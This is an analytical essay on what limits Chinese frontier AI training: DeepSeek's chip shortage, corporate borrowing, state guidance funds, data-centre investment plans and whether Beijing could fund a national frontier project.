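
According to the extracts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably Nvidia's H100 generation, and most had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train models as large as the biggest ones, which use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese models use tens of billions. He said he would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s to train a model that large, not counting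 chips for research.

Press accounts of how far DeepSeek trails differ because Liang gave several answers in a single remark: 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12. He summed this up as two years behind with a twentieth of the American compute. These were clearly loose estimates, so they don't establish the size of the lag. He was much firmer about the cause, which he said was resources and hardly talent at all.

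Liang is cited as evidence for the finance explanation because he said "can't afford". His Chinese expression, *xun bu qi*, usually implies a lack of money, but it can also mean that something is beyond one's capacity. He explained it by counting chips and gave no price. Other remarks do point to money. He said that DeepSeek's capital could not support American levels of spending on high-quality training data, so half of its most important researchers were labelling data themselves. He also complained that China spreads its resources over too many labs.

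But Liang sounded just as short of chips. He said a lack of compute had stopped DeepSeek from scaling up, and that he would buy as many chips as he could get at a reasonable price, ideally spending all the new money within six months. He thought Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's at a somewhat higher price, though it takes four of them to do the work of one Nvidia chip and they stay useful for three years instead of five. The bottleneck was how many Huawei could make.

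A rough calculation shows how a shortage of chips can also become a shortage of money. Sellers on the Chinese second-hand site Goofish have listed Nvidia's DGX B300 server, which holds eight chips of the GB300's generation, for nearly $3 million, about eight times the American price, Stan reports. At that rate 50,000 chips would cost almost $19 billion, compared with some $2.3 billion in America. DeepSeek's first funding round would have covered the American bill three times over but less than half of the Chinese one. Asking prices for single servers are a poor guide to the price of bulk orders, and these totals leave out buildings and networking. Even so, a good part of the apparent lack of money comes from the price of getting around export controls.

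DeepSeek's low revenue is also partly a choice. Liang said he prices access to the models so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months, and that doubling the price would nearly double revenue because customers would use about as much. Instead, he had cut the price of one model by three quarters. But DeepSeek raised prices in August, which suggests that he has since changed his mind because of investors or costs.

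If equipment really pays for itself in ten months, borrowing to buy more should be easy, and the shortage is of chips. But this applies only to chips that serve customers, because chips used for research and training earn nothing directly. Liang also claimed that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were several times higher than his.

In October DeepSeek raised another $15 billion, nearly double its original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reported that computing power is the priority for the new money and that the company is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek has now raised more than $20 billion in about five months, so it is no longer good evidence that Chinese labs can't find money. It may be an exception, since few other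 labs are as famous or have a founder who can put in 20 billion yuan.

### Reasons to doubt that money is the limit

ByteDance is the strongest evidence against the view that finance sets the limit. It reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China in September. Together with last year's profit of roughly $50 billion, that would cover even the $70 billion upper end of its 2026 spending plans. The company adding the most to Chinese AI spending this year therefore seems to have enough money for now.

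Other large companies can borrow cheaply too. The median rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8 per cent in 2025, and long-term yuan bonds from Tencent and Baidu paid about 2.6 per cent. Borrowing $100 billion at such rates instead of the American rate would save around $1.7 billion a year. But Caixin Global reports that Moody's considers Chinese technology companies less financially flexible than American ones because their revenues are smaller. Yap also warns that rising bad loans elsewhere could make Chinese banks lend less.

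The five American companies' finances are hardly secure. Their free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was about 85 per cent below the half-year average for 2025, and bond buyers have become choosier. According to Huxiu, investors bid for nearly five dollars of bonds for every dollar on offer in February and for less than two in July. If the companies could no longer sell bonds, American spending could fall quickly and the gap would shrink without any change in China.

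*The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) argues that China would cope better with a long downturn because state banks and funds can keep refinancing projects that private investors would abandon, but concedes that they may also keep bad projects alive. *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* (China Banking News) describes how some Chinese commentators go further and see this "patient capital" as a reason China will win. The argument is stronger for data centres and chip factories than for the labs, which rely on private investors and face a stock market that has just fallen by two fifths.

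Alibaba expects its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, once T-Head is supplying chips in volume. If it keeps burning cash at the September quarter's rate until then, it will need about 240 billion yuan, or three and a half times what it raised in August. It can probably raise that much while banks lend at under 3 per cent. But its heaviest spending is still to come, so it may well need more, and it would have to raise the money from investors who are already nervous about AI.

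## The case that the state favours chips and wide use of AI over the largest models

The Chinese state spends heavily on AI, but mostly on chip factories, data centres and the spread of AI through the economy. Private investors provide most of the funding for companies that train frontier models, though the state could step in where they hold back. If this pattern reflects what the government wants, Chinese spending on the largest training runs could stay low even if chips were plentiful and credit were cheap.

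*China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the German think tank MERICS, finds that the state gives its heaviest support to chips and much less direct help to model developers. Rhodium Group expects this to continue, and thinks that even a more aggressive state would probably keep directing its money to chips.

The state-backed investment bank CICC says Chinese investment has concentrated on advanced chips and other underlying technology because American controls left the country short of compute (The Star, *China wants chips, US needs power*, 2026). If CICC is right, the state's preference is partly a response to the chip shortage, so preference and shortage are hard to separate as explanations.

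### The investment funds

The state buys into companies mainly through guidance funds, which are government-backed and take stakes in favoured industries. The best known is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which started in 2014 with the Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank as its main backers. According to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, it had 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase and 204 billion in its second, which began in 2019. The first phase backed the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and several suppliers of equipment and materials.

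Big Fund III dates from May 2024 and has 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two phases combined. It is meant to increase production of AI chips and the machines that make them. Labs could eventually benefit from having more chips to buy, but the fund does not pay for training runs.

The national AI industry investment fund could invest in a model developer, but it is only about a sixth the size of Big Fund III. The Ministry of Finance and the industry ministry set it up with 60 billion yuan in January 2025, days after the United States tightened its chip controls. It invests in young companies across the AI supply chain, from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars. Less than a year later, the Ministry of Finance and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, added a 100-billion-yuan venture capital guidance fund. Its regional sub-funds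 have signed more than 25 deals in fields including AI, chips, quantum technology and drugs.

Local governments run many of the other funds. Leia Wang puts the capital committed to all guidance funds by the end of 2024 at 7.7 trillion yuan. That money was promised over two decades, some of it for ordinary infrastructure, so the total is a poor measure of what a lab could raise today.

*Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, instead estimates that government venture funds invested $912 billion in a decade, with 23 per cent, or about $210 billion, going to AI-related firms. "AI-related" must be a very broad category, because the brief counts 1.4 million such firms, while the researchers found only a little over 9,000 AI firms when they searched business registrations for AI keywords.

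These funds can formally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but Leia Wang argues that companies often face demands for returns within three to five. Local officials change posts about that often and want results before they move, and many require companies to invest locally in exchange for the money. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also let investors demand their money back, with interest, if a company misses a target such as a date for its stock-market listing. These terms are a poor fit for a lab that wants to spend billions on one training run and may have nothing to sell afterwards.

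### Data centres, loans and vouchers

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, 2-trillion-yuan ($295 billion) plan for a national network of data centres using at least 80 per cent domestic chips. According to *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (Trivium China, 2026), officials had given the same figure in January 2025 as a projection of the total investment the construction would generate, not as a state budget. Trivium also considered the sum small, at about $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of American hyperscalers' capital spending.

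Seven weeks after Bloomberg's report, the NDRC published a figure twice as large. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) quotes NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi as expecting 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies. This is also a projection. 刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, reports that Jiang attributed it to unnamed institutions and listed it alongside more than 5 trillion yuan for power grids and about 5 trillion for underground pipes. Xinhua describes the whole programme as a way to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, which data centres can do even if no one trains a frontier model in them.

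Companies may have intended to spend much of the 4 trillion yuan anyway. Rhodium's capex forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to more than 2.1 trillion, over half the five-year total, though the two figures may not cover the same spending.

Some of the companies are state-owned. *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视, says that China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on computing networks in the first half of 2026, up from 9.1 billion a year earlier. China Unicom raised its computing investment by more than 80 per cent and China Telecom by more than 97 per cent. China Mobile's spending was still less than a fifth of Tencent's capex over the same six months.

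State-dominated banks supply far more money than the national funds, but to a much wider range of borrowers. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) puts outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology firms at 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, up 21 per cent in a year. That implies about 570 billion yuan of net new lending across all kinds of technology firms.

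Direct help with training costs is tiny by comparison. MERICS describes local vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 per cent of a start-up's computing bill. Shenzhen, the most generous city, capped its vouchers at a total of 500 million yuan a year, less than Tencent's average daily capex of almost 900 million yuan in the September quarter of 2026.

The NDRC's plans for the next stage also lean towards adoption. According to 金融界's *国家发改委：十五五算力网将新增直接投资4万亿，人工智能相关行业保持30%以上的高增长* (2026), Jiang promised more basic research and better data, but also said that applications should lead development and that the state would speed up work on national bases for piloting those applications.

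### The sums on one scale

The table converts these amounts into yuan per year, with the companies' capex at the top for comparison. Each of the three national funds has two annual figures. One assumes the fund spends all its money in five years, the interval between the Big Fund's phases, and the other assumes it takes fifteen.

| Source of money | Total | Billion yuan per year | What it pays for |
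|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' AI capex, Rhodium forecast | 932bn yuan in 2026 | 932 | Chips, servers, data centres |
| Computing networks, July 2026 projection | 4tn yuan, 2026–2030 | 800 | Computing infrastructure, mostly bought by companies |
| Data-centre plan, January 2025 projection | 2tn yuan over five years | 400 | Data centres |
| Bank loans to smaller technology firms | 3.27tn yuan outstanding | about 570 (net new, 2024) | Technology firms of every kind |
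| Government venture funds, AI-related part | about $210bn over a decade | about 140 | Stakes in a broad range of firms |
| Big Fund III | 344bn yuan | 69 or 23 | Stakes in chip companies |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 100bn yuan | 20 or 7 | Stakes in young technology firms |
| National AI fund | 60bn yuan | 12 or 4 | Stakes in young AI firms |

Adding up the rows would count a lot of money twice. The projections for data centres and computing networks overlap with each other and with the companies' capex, which already includes the state telecom operators. Guidance funds overlap too, because they often invest through other funds. The 100-billion-yuan fund puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller ones, so the same yuan can be counted at each level.

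Even if the three national funds did not overlap and spent everything within five years, they would supply about 100 billion yuan a year, roughly a ninth of the companies' 2026 capex. Beijing set aside much more, 1.24 trillion yuan, for science and technology in 2025, according to China Banking News, but that budget covers far more than AI.

### The state's share of the AI industry

Rhodium's breakdown of equity investment since 2023, as Huxiu summarises it, fits the view that the state prefers chips. Government guidance funds and state investment platforms supplied 47 per cent of the money for AI chips and servers, and banks, mostly state-owned, supplied another 14 per cent. The government's direct share was about 30 per cent in AI cloud computing, while developers of models and applications relied mostly on private capital.

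According to Huxiu, the state has a practical reason as well as a strategic one to favour chips and servers, which, unlike a lab's researchers, can serve as collateral and show up in official statistics.

But the label "private" can be misleading in Chinese venture capital. Leia Wang writes that state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new commitments to venture funds in 2024. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* gives a figure of 78 per cent for 2023, counting state-owned firms. If a private manager raises money from a city government and puts it into a lab, the investment may look private. If Rhodium's breakdown doesn't trace money back to the fund's own investors, it understates the state's part in funding models.

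The Stanford brief summarises a 2024 working paper by Martin Beraja and three co-authors, who traced government venture investments from 2000 to 2023 through intermediate funds and linked over 90 per cent of the money to specific firms. They found that government funds invested across the country, including in poorer regions, partly because local funds often have to invest locally. Private funds clustered along the rich coast.

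The AI firms that government funds chose had produced less software than those that private funds chose. Their output then grew faster, by 500 per cent by 2023, but from a lower base, and they still produced less in total. Among the 4,115 AI firms with both kinds of investor, 71 per cent got government money first. The researchers think government investment encourages private investors to follow, but government funds may simply invest earlier.

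A system that spreads money over thousands of firms in every province is poorly suited to frontier training runs, which need concentrated funding. However, the data end in 2023, before the big Chinese labs raised most of their money, and DeepSeek's latest funding round suggests the pattern may be changing.

Named private investors supplied nearly all the money in DeepSeek's June round, so any state fund could have contributed only a small share. But The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the October round included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Company records list China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. It is unclear whether the national AI fund took a stake in either round.

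State money has therefore reached at least one leading lab, which weakens the claim that Beijing leaves such labs to private investors. But the state companies invested alongside Tencent, CATL and several investment firms, which looks more like joining a popular deal than leading a national project.

### Whether Beijing could pay for a frontier project

China could afford a state-led frontier project if its leaders came to see the most capable models as decisive. Huxiu reports that AI will account for only about 1.5 to 2 per cent of China's total investment in 2027. If that share is based on Rhodium's capex forecast of $193 billion, total investment will be between 65 and 86 trillion yuan. Moving another percentage point of total investment into AI would add 650 to 860 billion yuan, which is most of what Chinese companies are spending on AI this year. Closing the spending gap with the United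 States, about $660 billion in 2026, would take 5 to 7 per cent of total investment.

At inflated second-hand prices, the 50,000 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng wants for a single cluster would cost about 127 billion yuan, a little over a third of Big Fund III.

Analysts who stress the state's financial power tend to argue that it could do more, but they do not predict a single national lab. Cheng, a commentator quoted by China Banking News who advocates patient capital, thinks China's policy banks and guidance funds can supply more money for AI than markets alone would. At the political level, Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for a nationwide mobilisation to make China self-reliant in AI, according to MERICS, though self-reliance is a different goal from having the best model.

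State support has had mixed results in other Chinese industries. Leia Wang points to solar panels and electric cars, where state money helped to create world-leading industries. About 500 electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 of them later closed, but in 2025 BYD outsold Tesla in battery-electric cars. Wang expects AI to be similarly crowded, with many failures.

Chips are a better precedent for a concentrated push. The state put money into a few national champions. Huawei leads the effort and, according to MERICS, has had access to as much as 70 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity. Tsinghua Unigroup, a high-profile beneficiary, collapsed. After more than ten years, the chips produced are useful but still well behind the best foreign ones.

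If Beijing decided on a frontier project, the first sign might be a change in who gets chips. Officials could reserve domestic chips for one or two labs, push labs to merge, or give one developer use of a state cluster for months. Some of the hardware already exists. The state's supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou runs 60,000 domestic AI chips, according to 刘, and Jiang said in July that the country's first all-domestic cluster of 100,000 chips had begun operating. The larger cluster has only half as many chips as Liang would need from Huawei, and it falls further short if its chips are older.

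More money would not quickly fix the chip shortage. If the state gave a lab 100 billion yuan, the lab would spend much of it outbidding other Chinese companies for the same limited supply of chips. Spending the money on chip factories would increase the supply, but only after several years. So a government that thought frontier models were decisive might spend much as Beijing does now, and the bias towards chips is weak evidence that Chinese leaders don't care about the largest models. Their spending will be better evidence of their priorities once domestic chips are plentiful.

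Beijing also has reasons to be wary of another spending drive. *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centres in which towns and counties sometimes beat major cities to new investment. Leia Wang writes that many centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

*算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026), published on 25 November in Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, warns in its title against everyone rushing into computing at once. It criticises local governments that bought chips to secure a place in the industry without checking who would use them. Many of these chips were low- or mid-range and aren't powerful enough for large models. If the computing centres fail to find customers, according to the article, local state companies could face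 years of debt and perhaps set off wider financial trouble.

Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) adds that the article echoed a warning Xi gave in Inner Mongolia in October against disorderly expansion. Two months before his visit, the region had signed 13 computing projects worth 136 billion yuan. The article also put national data-centre rack occupancy at 71.4 per cent at the end of June. This is consistent with Leia Wang's much lower figures, since a rack can be full of servers that do very little.

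The warning is a reason to avoid another round of building by local governments, but it is hardly an argument against frontier compute. Study Times says that high-end computing is scarce and that the leading internet companies keep their advanced chips in full use, partly for training. A planner could read that as a reason to concentrate chips in fewer organisations. The article calls for the market to play the decisive role, though, which would leave the largest training runs to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.
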